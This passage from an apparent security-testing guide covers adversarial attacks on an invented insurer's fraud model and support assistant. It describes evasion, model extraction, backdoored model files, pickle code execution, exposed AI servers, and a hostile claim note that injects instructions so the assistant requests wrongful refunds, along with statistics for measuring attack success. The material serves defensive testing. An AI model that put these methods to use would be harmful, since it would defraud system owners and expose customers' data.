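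The testers have ten working days at the insurer and must also test the assistant, so they spend four days on the fraud model. The estimates below are for this invented client. A large neural network would take much longer to retrain. With a third week, the testers could repeat the evasion test at the website's real pace.

| Attack and NIST identifier | With the model and its data | From outside only | When it belongs in scope |
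| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion (NISTAML.022) | 1.5 days | 3 to 5 days, mostly waiting for the rate limit | Someone gains from a wrong decision |
| Extraction (NISTAML.031) | 1 day | A week or more of waiting | Outsiders can see scores or decisions, or the model is valuable in itself |
| Membership inference (NISTAML.033) | Half a day | 2 or 3 days, plus records that the owner knows to be in or out | Being in the training data is a secret |
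| Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | 1 day, plus a night of training | Unsafe, since it means feeding false claims to the live pipeline | Outsiders supply training data and the owner retrains regularly |

If the engagement is short, the testers can drop membership inference first, but they should keep evasion testing because a false claim that avoids investigation costs the insurer money directly.

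### The 2019 attack on Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint sells software that screens companies' email for spam and attacks. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security found a way to evade it, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which classes the case as an exercise. The software wrote its scores into email headers, where the researchers could collect them. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the flaw's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, the scores were enough to build a "copy-cat" classifier. The researchers studied the copy to learn what raised and lowered a score, then wrote malicious emails that scored well. The live system did not detect these emails, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

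The attack combined extraction with evasion, and it depended on a score that email recipients didn't need to see. The insurer's website has the same fault.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint pointed out that customers commonly use the classifier, a spam engine, together with another scoring service. The objection is reasonable, since an email that fools one engine may still fail a second check. Testers should therefore measure whether a changed input gets through the whole system.

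The case now has a public vulnerability number and an entry in ATLAS, and Vassilev and colleagues list it among demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild. Companies were slower to act on such research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning. In 2022, other researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

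### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff from Meta and Norton, argue that the practitioners have a point. Their argument has four premises:

1. An attacker has to beat a whole system, of which the model is one part. Facebook's spam defences check in turn for automation, illegitimate access, abnormal activity and forbidden content. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer stopped him.
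2. Outsiders seldom have the access that gradients require. Many companies hide the model and its output, and users see only a delayed consequence, such as a call from an investigator.
3. Attackers weigh costs against gains. The head of AI at the security company Sophos says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark, and that the optimisation is cheap by comparison.
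4. Cheap methods already work.

They conclude that criminals have little reason to compute gradients, and that defenders may sensibly deal with commoner threats first.

Their evidence for the last premise comes from a commercial detector that identifies phishing web pages from their images. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 domains that phishing campaigns most often imitated, it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers searched these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after reviewing 4,600 pages.

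Each of the 100 pages used at least one simple trick. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the name, 13 had no logo, and 11 had a stretched one. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. The researchers thought it unlikely that attackers had used gradients to make any of the pages, but conceded that only the attackers could know for certain.

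They also studied a 2021 contest in which people altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries but made their last submission on day 42, while one person working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. Even so, query counts alone are a poor basis for budgeting a test. At the insurer's 20 saves an hour, 320 queries would take 16 hours and 9,982, which probably came from an automated attack, would take about three weeks.

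Microsoft's AI red team agrees with the conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They also note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings of characters that optimisation produces. Their evidence includes the phishing study, so the two papers aren't fully independent. A newer paper on network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), says there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it also bases this claim on work by Apruzzese.

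In the phishing study, the researchers examined only pages with uncertain detector scores. A well-optimised page might have received a confident "safe" score and never reached the analysts. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common among pages the detector was uncertain about, but it can't show how many sophisticated attacks the detector missed.

Costs and gains also vary between targets. A customer padding one claim by £300 won't build a copy of the fraud model, but a gang with 200 policies might. The cost argument implies that attacks will be more elaborate where the gain is larger, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out powerful attackers in future. If AI coding tools make the engineering cheaper, elaborate attacks could become worthwhile against small targets too.

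The premise about access fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker can compute gradients on their own machine for as long as they like. When a company fine-tunes a public model, attackers can practise on the original, which is similar to the company's version. The Proofpoint researchers gained some of the same advantage against a closed system by building a copy of it.

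Attackers without gradients can still optimise an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and repeats. This takes more attempts than an attack with gradients, so the rate limit matters more.

On present evidence, testers should try simple methods first, then use full access to find the worst case. At the insurer, they ask a claims investigator how people already avoid suspicion, and apply those tricks by hand to 200 false claims that the model catches. They then run an automated search on the same claims with up to 1,000 queries per claim, and finally a search with the model file and no query limit. If the tricks alone get 30 claims through, the insurer has a weakness that any customer could exploit. If only the unlimited search succeeds, the insurer should concentrate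 on keeping the model file and its scores away from outsiders.

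## Servers, training pipelines and model files

The insurer's fraud model is stored in a password-protected registry on a server, so a fraudster who wants it may find it easier to steal the password than to copy the model one query at a time. The rest of an AI-backed service also depends on servers and passwords, which attackers were compromising long before these services used AI models.

### The systems around a model

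Eight kinds of component are worth checking, though a client may have only some of them. The table gives a typical weakness for each.

| Component | Its job | Typical weakness | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference server | Loads a model and answers requests | No login, or an outdated version | Free use of the model, and sometimes other users' prompts |
| Notebook server | Runs data scientists' code from a browser | No login | The power to run code with the data scientists' access |
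| Experiment tracker | Records the settings and results of each training run | Too many people can read it | Passwords saved among the settings, and the location of data and model files |
| Model registry | Stores model versions | Too many accounts can write to it | A copy of the model, or the chance to replace it |
| Vector database | Holds the passages that retrieval searches | No login | The text of the documents, and the chance to add some |
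| Observability dashboard | Displays logs, errors and workload | Strangers can reach it | Customers' conversations, and error messages that help to correct a failed attack |
| Cloud credentials | Let software use the cloud account | More permissions than the job needs | Storage, databases and other servers |
| Provider keys | Let software call a rented model | Someone saved them in code or a settings file | Use of the model at the owner's expense |

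Missing logins are common partly because developers expected people to run these tools on a single machine or a private network. Most AI tools ship without authentication, according to *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz. Its examples include Marimo notebooks, the vector databases ChromaDB and Milvus, and Ollama, a program for running language models locally. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

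A gateway such as LiteLLM passes a company's requests to several model providers, so it may hold an API key for each. It may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets access to all of these.

Testers can demonstrate most of these weaknesses without taking anything. To show that a login is missing, they connect from a machine that shouldn't have access and ask for something harmless, such as the list of stored models. To show that a key found in a settings file works, they use it to make one call that returns only the account name. An old version number is weaker evidence because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the number, so testers confirm the flaw on the copy.

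### What researchers found on the open internet

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. The researchers found 175,108 publicly reachable machines running Ollama in 130 countries. They saw 36% of these machines only once, and about 23,000 machines produced most of the sightings, so the total overstates how many an attacker could rely on. About 48% advertised the ability to call tools, though a model can support tool calls without anyone having connected a tool. SentinelLABS rates tool access without a login as the most severe risk it found.

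Intruders can use such a machine to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. If the machine also searches company documents, they can ask it what those documents contain. The Hacker News (2026) describes a criminal operation, reported by Pillar Security, that scans for open model servers, checks the quality of their answers and sells access to them. SentinelLABS recommends the same logins, monitoring and network controls for these servers as for any other service that outsiders can reach.

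In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr of the security firm Intruder describes scanning about a million exposed services. He found them mainly through web addresses containing names such as "ai" or "llm". The results differed greatly between products.

| Software | Instances on the internet | Open without a login | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollama | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | About 31% |
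| Langflow, for building agents | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise, for building agents | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Marr calls AI infrastructure more vulnerable on average than any other software his firm has investigated. The table suggests that a product's default settings matter a great deal, since almost every Open WebUI owner had a login. His Ollama test is a good model for restraint. He sent the word "Hello", counted the servers that replied, and explored no further even when a reply suggested that a server handled medical data. On one open Flowise instance he could see a list of stored credentials but not their values, though a visitor could still have used the tools that relied on them. Intruder reported the serious flaws to the owners where it could.

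Ray, a framework that spreads AI computing jobs across many machines, has a dashboard that accepts jobs without a login. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using this to run their own programs on exposed servers. Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw, because they tell users to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network, and no new version removes this behavior.

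*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo's researchers found in November 2025. The attackers submitted a job through the open dashboard, then used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster. They mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and opened remote-control sessions. They limited their processor use to about 60% to avoid notice. When a job failed, they read the error in the dashboard's logs and corrected the next attempt. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, against a few thousand at the time of the first report. The figure is not a count of victims, and it includes some decoys. The remedy is to configure the network so that strangers can't reach the dashboard. GitLab, which hosted the attackers' code, removed their account on 5 November, but they had moved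 to GitHub by 10 November.

Wiz ran decoy servers, known as honeypots, for 90 days and saw attackers use two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway. The first gave anyone whose access token failed the check unrestricted access to the gateway's tool connections, so any token worked. The second was in a feature for testing a new tool connection, which ran whatever command the request contained. Attackers used it to install a cryptocurrency miner, and had their program return a valid reply so that the connection test appeared to succeed. Some intruders then read the gateway's master key from its memory, which takes knowledge of how LiteLLM works internally. Wiz advises companies to install fixes quickly, since attackers often start work as soon as a fix appears in public code. It also recommends narrow permissions, limits on outgoing connections, and an alert whenever an AI server starts a command shell.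 Because the decoys held no real company's data, the study does not show how much the attackers would have stolen.

### Model files that run code

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code. The best-known cause is Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and these can make the loading program call a function named in the file. Legitimate files use this to do things like create an empty table for the model's weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run during loading, before the model makes any predictions, and the model may work normally afterwards.

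*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight ways of saving a model that can let the file run code when it is loaded, including the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Some, such as NumPy's, run code only under certain settings. In the study's example of a malicious file, extra code at the front would delete everything on the developer's machine.

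A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run. It has a header with the name, type and size of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without calling any function named in the file. *PickleBall* (2025), a project on loading pickle-based models securely, cites a 2023 security review of the safetensors library by the firm Trail of Bits, and work on hijacking the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face, a public model repository. A tester should therefore ask who converted a file and where, as well as what format it is in.

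A safer format still can't show that a model's numbers are the right ones. Some models also come with their own Python code, which a user may allow to run. The program that loads the model can have ordinary bugs too. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes one in Ollama's loader for GGUF, a format that holds a model's numbers and settings. The loader could read past the end of a block of memory, which let a stranger obtain system prompts, API keys and other users' conversations. Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, ten weeks before the security firm Cyera disclosed the flaw.

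Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet, far more than either SentinelLABS or Marr found. The three used different methods, and a client cannot learn anything about its own servers from their counts.

A tester can demonstrate the risk of a pickle file by making one that does something harmless and visible when loaded. The test files in *DITTO* (2026), a project on scanning pickle-based models, print "Yippie!". A penetration tester might have the file write the time and the current account name to a log. The log entry proves that code ran, and the client can use the account name to work out what a hostile file could have reached. The tester does this on an isolated copy and also runs the client's own scanner on the file, since existing scanners miss some dangerous files.

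### The video-processing flaw

The outdated component that Microsoft's AI red team found in a video-processing AI application was FFmpeg, an open-source program for handling media. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the attack in four steps:

1. The testers scanned the services that the application used.
2. They made a malicious playlist file. Such a file normally lists the addresses from which a player should fetch the pieces of a video.
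3. They sent the file to the service.
4. They watched the service's replies for details of internal resources.

This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them. It works because internal systems often accept requests from a neighbouring server that a firewall would block if they came from outside. The team recorded the impact as unauthorised privilege escalation but wrote only that an attacker could potentially reach internal resources, so it is unclear how far the testers went. The application's owners updated FFmpeg, which removed the flaw, and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access, which limits the damage future flaws could cause.

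The model played no part in any of this. Whether the flaw counts as an "AI finding" depends on what the label is for. To check whether an attack needs the model, a tester can imagine replacing it with a program that returns the same sentence to every request. The video attack would still work, as would the attacks on flaws in Ray and LiteLLM, but EchoLeak, in which a hostile email steered Microsoft's Copilot, would fail.

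The same thought experiment shows that the insurer's refund problem has two parts. The refund tool paid all 50 requests sent to it directly, without the model, so its missing checks are an ordinary flaw, whereas using a claim note to steer the assistant depends on the model.

The answer helps determine who repairs the flaw and how to retest it, but the flaw should go in the report either way. If Microsoft's testers had looked only for weaknesses in the model, the vulnerability in the video application would have remained unfixed. For each finding, a report can state where the fault lies and whether the attack needs the model.

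### Do ordinary weaknesses cause most of the serious results?

Many practitioners think traditional security failures are still a leading problem in AI systems. In a talk listed as BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), Microsoft's AI red team said that prompt injection gets the attention but "traditional security failures are still top billing". One of its two examples was credentials left in Copilot's source code. The other was jailbreaking a code-running tool to run code, an attack that depends on the model. The talk's summary gives no counts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't break down their findings by kind, so the claim rests on the experience of practitioners.

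The best published numbers come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) lists the most common findings from its 2024 tests of applications built on language models. The last column is a judgement about whether the attack needs a model.

| Finding | Share of findings | Needs a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection (input that changes a database command) | 19.4% | No |
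| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | Arguable |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | Yes |
| Stored cross-site scripting (a script saved on a page that runs in later visitors' browsers) | 9.7% | No |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | Usually |
| Overreliance on the model | 2.4% | Yes |

The two conventional flaws account for 29.1% of the findings, and the four that clearly or usually involve a model account for 23.6%. Which group is larger depends on how insecure output handling is classified, since it requires both a model's text and ordinary software that trusts it. Counting insecure output handling as an AI weakness puts the AI group ahead by 38.1% to 29.1%, while counting it as conventional puts the conventional group ahead by 43.6% to 23.6%. Another third of the findings are not in the chart.

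The chart also covers findings of every severity, so it can't show which kind does the most harm. Cobalt reports that 32% of all findings in its tests of AI applications were serious, meaning high or critical risk. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, its announcement of the following year's results, gives the same 32%, compared with 12% across all its tests. Both 32% figures include ordinary flaws found in AI applications, such as SQL injection. The gap could mean that AI-specific flaws are more dangerous, that companies build AI applications in a hurry, or that an ordinary flaw does more damage when an assistant is connected to many other systems.

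The repair rates are weak evidence against the practitioners. Clients had fixed only 21% of the serious findings in the 2025 report and 38% a year later, the lowest rate for any kind of application Cobalt tests. A client can fix an SQL injection itself but may have to wait for the provider to fix a flaw in a rented model, which Cobalt gives as one reason for the backlog. The low rate therefore suggests that many serious findings involve the model, although clients neglecting ordinary flaws would also produce a low rate.

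Prompt injection ranks lower in incident records than in practitioners' judgement. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that it came first because the practitioners' vote carried three-quarters of the weight. OWASP attributes the low count to existing defences, but the count also depends on where the records came from. ReversingLabs says they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that software classifiers sorted them. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely installed products, so an injection that worked on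 one insurer's private assistant would probably never appear there.

Wiz's decoys recorded both kinds of attack. Attackers used the LiteLLM flaws and also sent prompts intended to make agents run a command, and some went on to install miners. But a decoy attracts people who scan the whole internet for easy targets. It doesn't receive ordinary business email, so it is a poor way to observe attacks that rely on a carefully written message.

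Some testers consider AI-specific and conventional flaws together. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* describes prompt injection as becoming serious when an attacker chains it with another flaw. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* calls the risk "additive, not substitutive", because an application with a language model can still have every weakness it would have had without one.

The data support the claims that conventional flaws are common in AI-backed services and that attackers use them. The claim that these flaws produce most of the serious results still rests on testimony, because none of these sources sorts serious findings by whether the attack needed a model. Cobalt and Microsoft presumably have records that could settle the question.

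### The insurer's model registry

The data scientists turn out to use notebooks on a shared server that nobody had mentioned. The insurer owns the server and adds it to the scope in writing.

Anyone on the office network can open the notebook server without a login. One notebook, saved in the spring, contains the password for the training pipeline's account. The registry's permission records show that this account can read and write every model version. Each night the live scoring server loads whichever version is labeled "current". The file is a pickle, and the server doesn't check who put it there.

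The testers use the equivalent account on the isolated copy, rather than the password on the live registry, to add a harmless file and label it "current". After the next load, the log shows the name of the scoring server's account, which can also read the claims database. Anyone in the office could therefore have run code with access to the insurer's most sensitive records.

The red team then adds a version of the fraud model that gives a low score to every claim naming one invented repair firm and leaves other scores unchanged. Accuracy on past claims barely changes. Attempting the same thing in the poisoning test took batches of false claims and a night of retraining.

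| Change | What it stops |
| --- | --- |
| Require a login for the notebook server | Strangers on the office network reading notebooks |
| Replace the pipeline's password and keep the new one out of notebooks | Use of the old password, including from saved copies of the notebook |
| Let the pipeline add versions, but have a second person apply the "current" label | One stolen account changing the live model |
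| Have the pipeline sign each file, and the scoring server check the signature before loading | Files that the pipeline didn't produce |
| Save the model in a format that holds only data | Code that runs during loading |
| Take away the scoring account's access to claims it doesn't need | A wider theft if code does run |

The server has to check the signature before it opens the file, because opening a pickle can run malicious code. Safetensors suits neural networks, but if the fraud model is a collection of decision trees, the data scientists would use the plain-data format that many tree libraries provide.

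The insurer also needs to know whether someone has already replaced the live model. The registry's log shows which account wrote each version, but everyone who found the password would appear under the same account. The data scientists retrain the model from the stored claims with the original settings, then compare its scores with the live model's on several thousand past claims. Small differences are normal. An investigator would need to examine any group of claims that share a repair firm and score much lower on the live model.

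## What counts as a finding: repeatability, severity and reporting

Anyone who tests a stolen password on the insurer's model registry gets the same result each time, but the support assistant's behavior varies between conversations. In the refund test, the testers planted a hostile claim note and held 200 conversations, and the assistant requested a wrongful refund in four of them. A tester who stopped after ten conversations would have had about an 82% chance of seeing no wrongful requests, and might have called the assistant safe. A tester who saw one on the first try might have reported a much worse problem, and the insurer's developers, trying the same note once, would probably have failed to reproduce it.

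In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers call a single successful attack an "existence proof" and accept it as a legitimate result of red teaming. A single failed attack proves much less.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate means little unless the report states four things:

- The goal is the outcome that counts as success. "The stand-in records a refund to anyone but the logged-in customer" is a usable goal, and "the assistant misbehaves" isn't.
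- An attempt may be one message, a whole conversation, or a batch of tries of which only the best counts.
- The number of trials should come with the number of different wordings tried.
- The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

How a study defines an attempt can change the success rate more than the attack does. The Microsoft researchers re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established one. The study collected one reply to each harmful request for the older method but 392 for the new one, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful of the 392. If each reply has a 1% chance of being a success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better.

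The researchers then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its replies set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one reply as harmful. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88% on that model, and many others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a tester who reports the best of 50 tries with an attack should also report the best of 50 tries without it.

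Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the politics category, the researchers thought answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a worse score even though it did nothing wrong.

### How much a small test can show

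Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 of 50 trials. The observed rate is 6%, but another 50 trials might produce one success or seven. The Wilson score interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 50, the middle of the range is (0.06 + 0.038) / 1.077, or 0.091, and the margin is 0.071. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

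*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) reports this interval for an automated test of nine open models. The test runs 25 conversations with each model, in which the attacker might, for example, pretend to be a teacher who wants to stop students from making fake passports. Qwen 3.5 35B failed 2 of the 25, with an interval of 2% to 25%. Ministral 3 14B failed 21, with an interval of 65% to 94%. So 25 trials are enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to tell Qwen from Nemotron 3 Super, which failed 3.

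A result of no successes in 60 trials is also weaker than it looks. If the true success rate were 5%, all 60 trials would still fail about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60), so the testers can rule out only rates above about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate highest rate that remains plausible.

An attacker can keep trying. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

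| Trials with no success | Highest plausible rate | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The insurer's scope allows 30,000 messages. At five messages per conversation, the testers can run 6,000 conversations, so one test of 3,000 would use half the budget. They might reserve a test of that size for the refund tool and run 300 conversations for each less important goal.

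### When tries are not independent

The 63% figure assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. That assumption fails if some wordings work and others don't. Suppose an attacker has 100 wordings. Ten work 10% of the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 1%. If he sends each wording once, he has a 65% chance of at least one success. If he picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times, his chance is only about 10%, because he has probably picked one that never works.

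The Microsoft researchers observed something similar when they made a model's replies more random. About 20% of replies still succeeded at all but the highest randomness settings, but the successes spread over more of the requests, so the chance of at least one success in 49 replies to a request went up.

The testers' own figures also depend on wording. If they try five wordings ten times each and all three successes come from one, the average success rate is 6%. But the successful wording worked 3 times in 10, with an interval of 11% to 60%, and the other four never worked.

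The target may also react to repeated attempts. The insurer's staff may notice 100 strange emails, or the provider may suspend the account. Within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals stay in its input and may influence its next reply. Some services reuse stored replies to repeated questions, so sending them 100 identical messages amounts to one trial. Repetition can also help the attacker, who can learn from each failure. A hostile claim note stays in the file, so one email creates a new attempt each time someone discusses that claim with the assistant.

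Testers can reduce these problems by starting a new conversation for each trial and reporting the results for each wording separately.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Reading thousands of replies takes too long, so testers often have a language model judge them. The judge's true-positive rate is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the expected result is

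observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the insurer's testers are measuring how often the assistant reveals another customer's details in its own words. A judge flags 40 of 500 conversations, or 8%. In an earlier check on replies the testers had marked by hand, it flagged 90 of 100 real leaks (90%) and 10 of 200 harmless replies (5%). The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%, which suggests about 18 leaks instead of 40.

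The correction is unreliable when successes are rare. If the false-positive rate were actually 7%, the answer would drop to 1.2%. If the judge had flagged only 4% of the conversations, the formula would give a negative rate, and the testers would learn only that leaks are too rare for this judge to measure. They should read all 40 flagged conversations to remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest to look for leaks the judge missed.

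A judge's error rates can also change with the attack. Lempinen and colleagues ran one version of their test with fixed messages and another in which a second language model rewrote each message to suit the target's last reply. The same small model judged both runs, and the researchers then checked its verdicts by hand.

| | Rewritten messages | Fixed messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes that the judge caught | 101 of 108 | 16 of 19 |
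| Failures that the judge flagged by mistake | 12 of 117 | 44 of 206 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 50% | 27% |
| Success rate according to the researchers | 48% | 8% |

Correcting the second run with the judge's error rates on the rewritten messages would give about 20%, more than double the rate the researchers found.

Errors like these can reverse a conclusion. By the judge's count, Qwen 3.5 failed 5 of 25 conversations with fixed messages and 2 with rewritten ones, which suggests that rewriting weakened the attack. By the researchers' count, it failed 1 and 3, which suggests the opposite. Neither difference means much with only 25 trials.

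Comparisons between target models have the same weakness. The Microsoft researchers describe two hypothetical models, each of which attacks break 50% of the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports attack success rates of 60% and 46%. They also cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

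In NVISO's demonstration, the automatic grader marked 93.33% of the tests as passed, but a manual review found a break it had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Those percentages fit a run of 15 tests in which the grader missed one of two breaks.

Testers can often avoid the problem by choosing a goal that ordinary software can check. In the refund test, the stand-in's log records every payment request, so nobody has to interpret the assistant's words.

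### Rating severity by what the attacker gains

A success rate measures how often an attack works, not how much it matters. Suppose the insurer's assistant reveals its system prompt, insults a customer and pays a refund to a stranger. The refund gives the attacker up to £100, and the refund tool accepted 50 requests in a row. The insult embarrasses the insurer but gives the attacker nothing. The system prompt is useless to him if it contains only notes about tone, but if it contains a password, its value depends on what the password gives access to.

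Security teams usually rate flaws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, what access they need, whether someone else has to act, and how much the attack harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of that system and others connected to it. The score doesn't measure how often an attack works. An insult scores 0 because it harms none of the three properties. A system prompt leaked to a logged-in customer scores 5.3 if the tester counts it as a small loss of confidentiality, and 0 if the text is worthless. The refund scores 7.1 if the tester counts the false payment as a serious loss of integrity, and 5.3 if they count it as a limited one.

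OWASP has a draft scoring system for agents, AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T, which depends on whether a working exploit exists, is normally 0.97. M is 1 if the agent has no effective protections and 0.67 if it has strong ones. The insurer's assistant can pay without a person's approval, takes orders in plain language, varies its output and keeps documents between sessions, so it scores 1 on each of those factors. It scores 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its partly traceable decisions and its link to the summariser, and 0 each for changing its identity and changing its code. F is therefore 6.

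*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced the table of categories Microsoft uses to rate AI flaws in its own products. In the table, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click something. An injection that only lets the attacker influence the output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately. Extracting a system prompt is "Not in scope".

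| Result | Attacker's gain | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS with no protections | Microsoft's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt leak | Nothing, unless it contains a secret | 0 or 5.3 (Medium) | 5.8 (Medium) or 8.0 (High) | Not in scope |
| Insult | Nothing | 0 | 5.8 (Medium) | Content-related issue |
| Refund to a stranger | Up to £100, repeatedly | 5.3 (Medium) or 7.1 (High) | 8.0 or 8.8 (High) | Critical, or Important if an ordinary chat counts as user interaction |

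The insult scores 5.8 because of a fault in the formula, which gives a Medium rating from the uplift alone when the CVSS score is 0. A careful assessor would not use AIVSS on something that isn't a security flaw, or would count only the factors that the flaw involves, but the factors in OWASP's scoring guide describe the agent as a whole. The formula also pushes most scores towards the top. It raises OWASP's first three worked examples from 9.4, 8.7 and 7.1 to 9.9, 9.7 and 9.4.

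OWASP's advice on using the scores is better than the formula. OWASP tells assessors not to average scores and to treat those within one severity band as equal. If a flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, the agent's powers are the main risk, so the owner should restrict its tools or autonomy before patching the flaw. OWASP also says its 0.67 limit on the credit for protections is provisional.

Microsoft's table fits Microsoft's products better than it fits an insurer. A customer who talks the assistant into a refund he isn't owed harms no other user, so neither of the higher ratings applies. A false claim that gets past the fraud model would count as a content-related issue, though such claims may be the insurer's most expensive problem. The table is stricter about poisoning, which it rates Critical when the model makes decisions that affect other people, as the fraud model does.

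Testers can still give a score, because the client's other security reports probably use one. They should also state what the attacker gains and how much effort it takes. For the refund, a 2% rate means about 50 conversations per successful payment, and the interval of 0.8% to 5.0% means roughly 20 to 130. The conversations are free for the attacker, so a low rate shouldn't lower the severity much. Microsoft (2026) also bases severity on real-world impact and exploitability, and has left its general criteria for requiring a fix unchanged.

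### Weaknesses that no patch removes

The insurer's developers can correct the refund tool in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to make a language model always ignore instructions in a document. Sinha and colleagues compare this problem to image classifiers, where more than a decade of research on adversarial examples has brought little progress. Conventional security has similar weaknesses. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure but too widely used to replace. In such cases the industry patches particular exploits, makes attacks harder and adds other layers of defence.

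Sinha and colleagues propose that testers report an unpatchable weakness as a class, and each instance of it as a separate vulnerability. Conventional security already does this with two public lists. CWE catalogues types of weakness, and CVE gives a number to each flaw found in a product.

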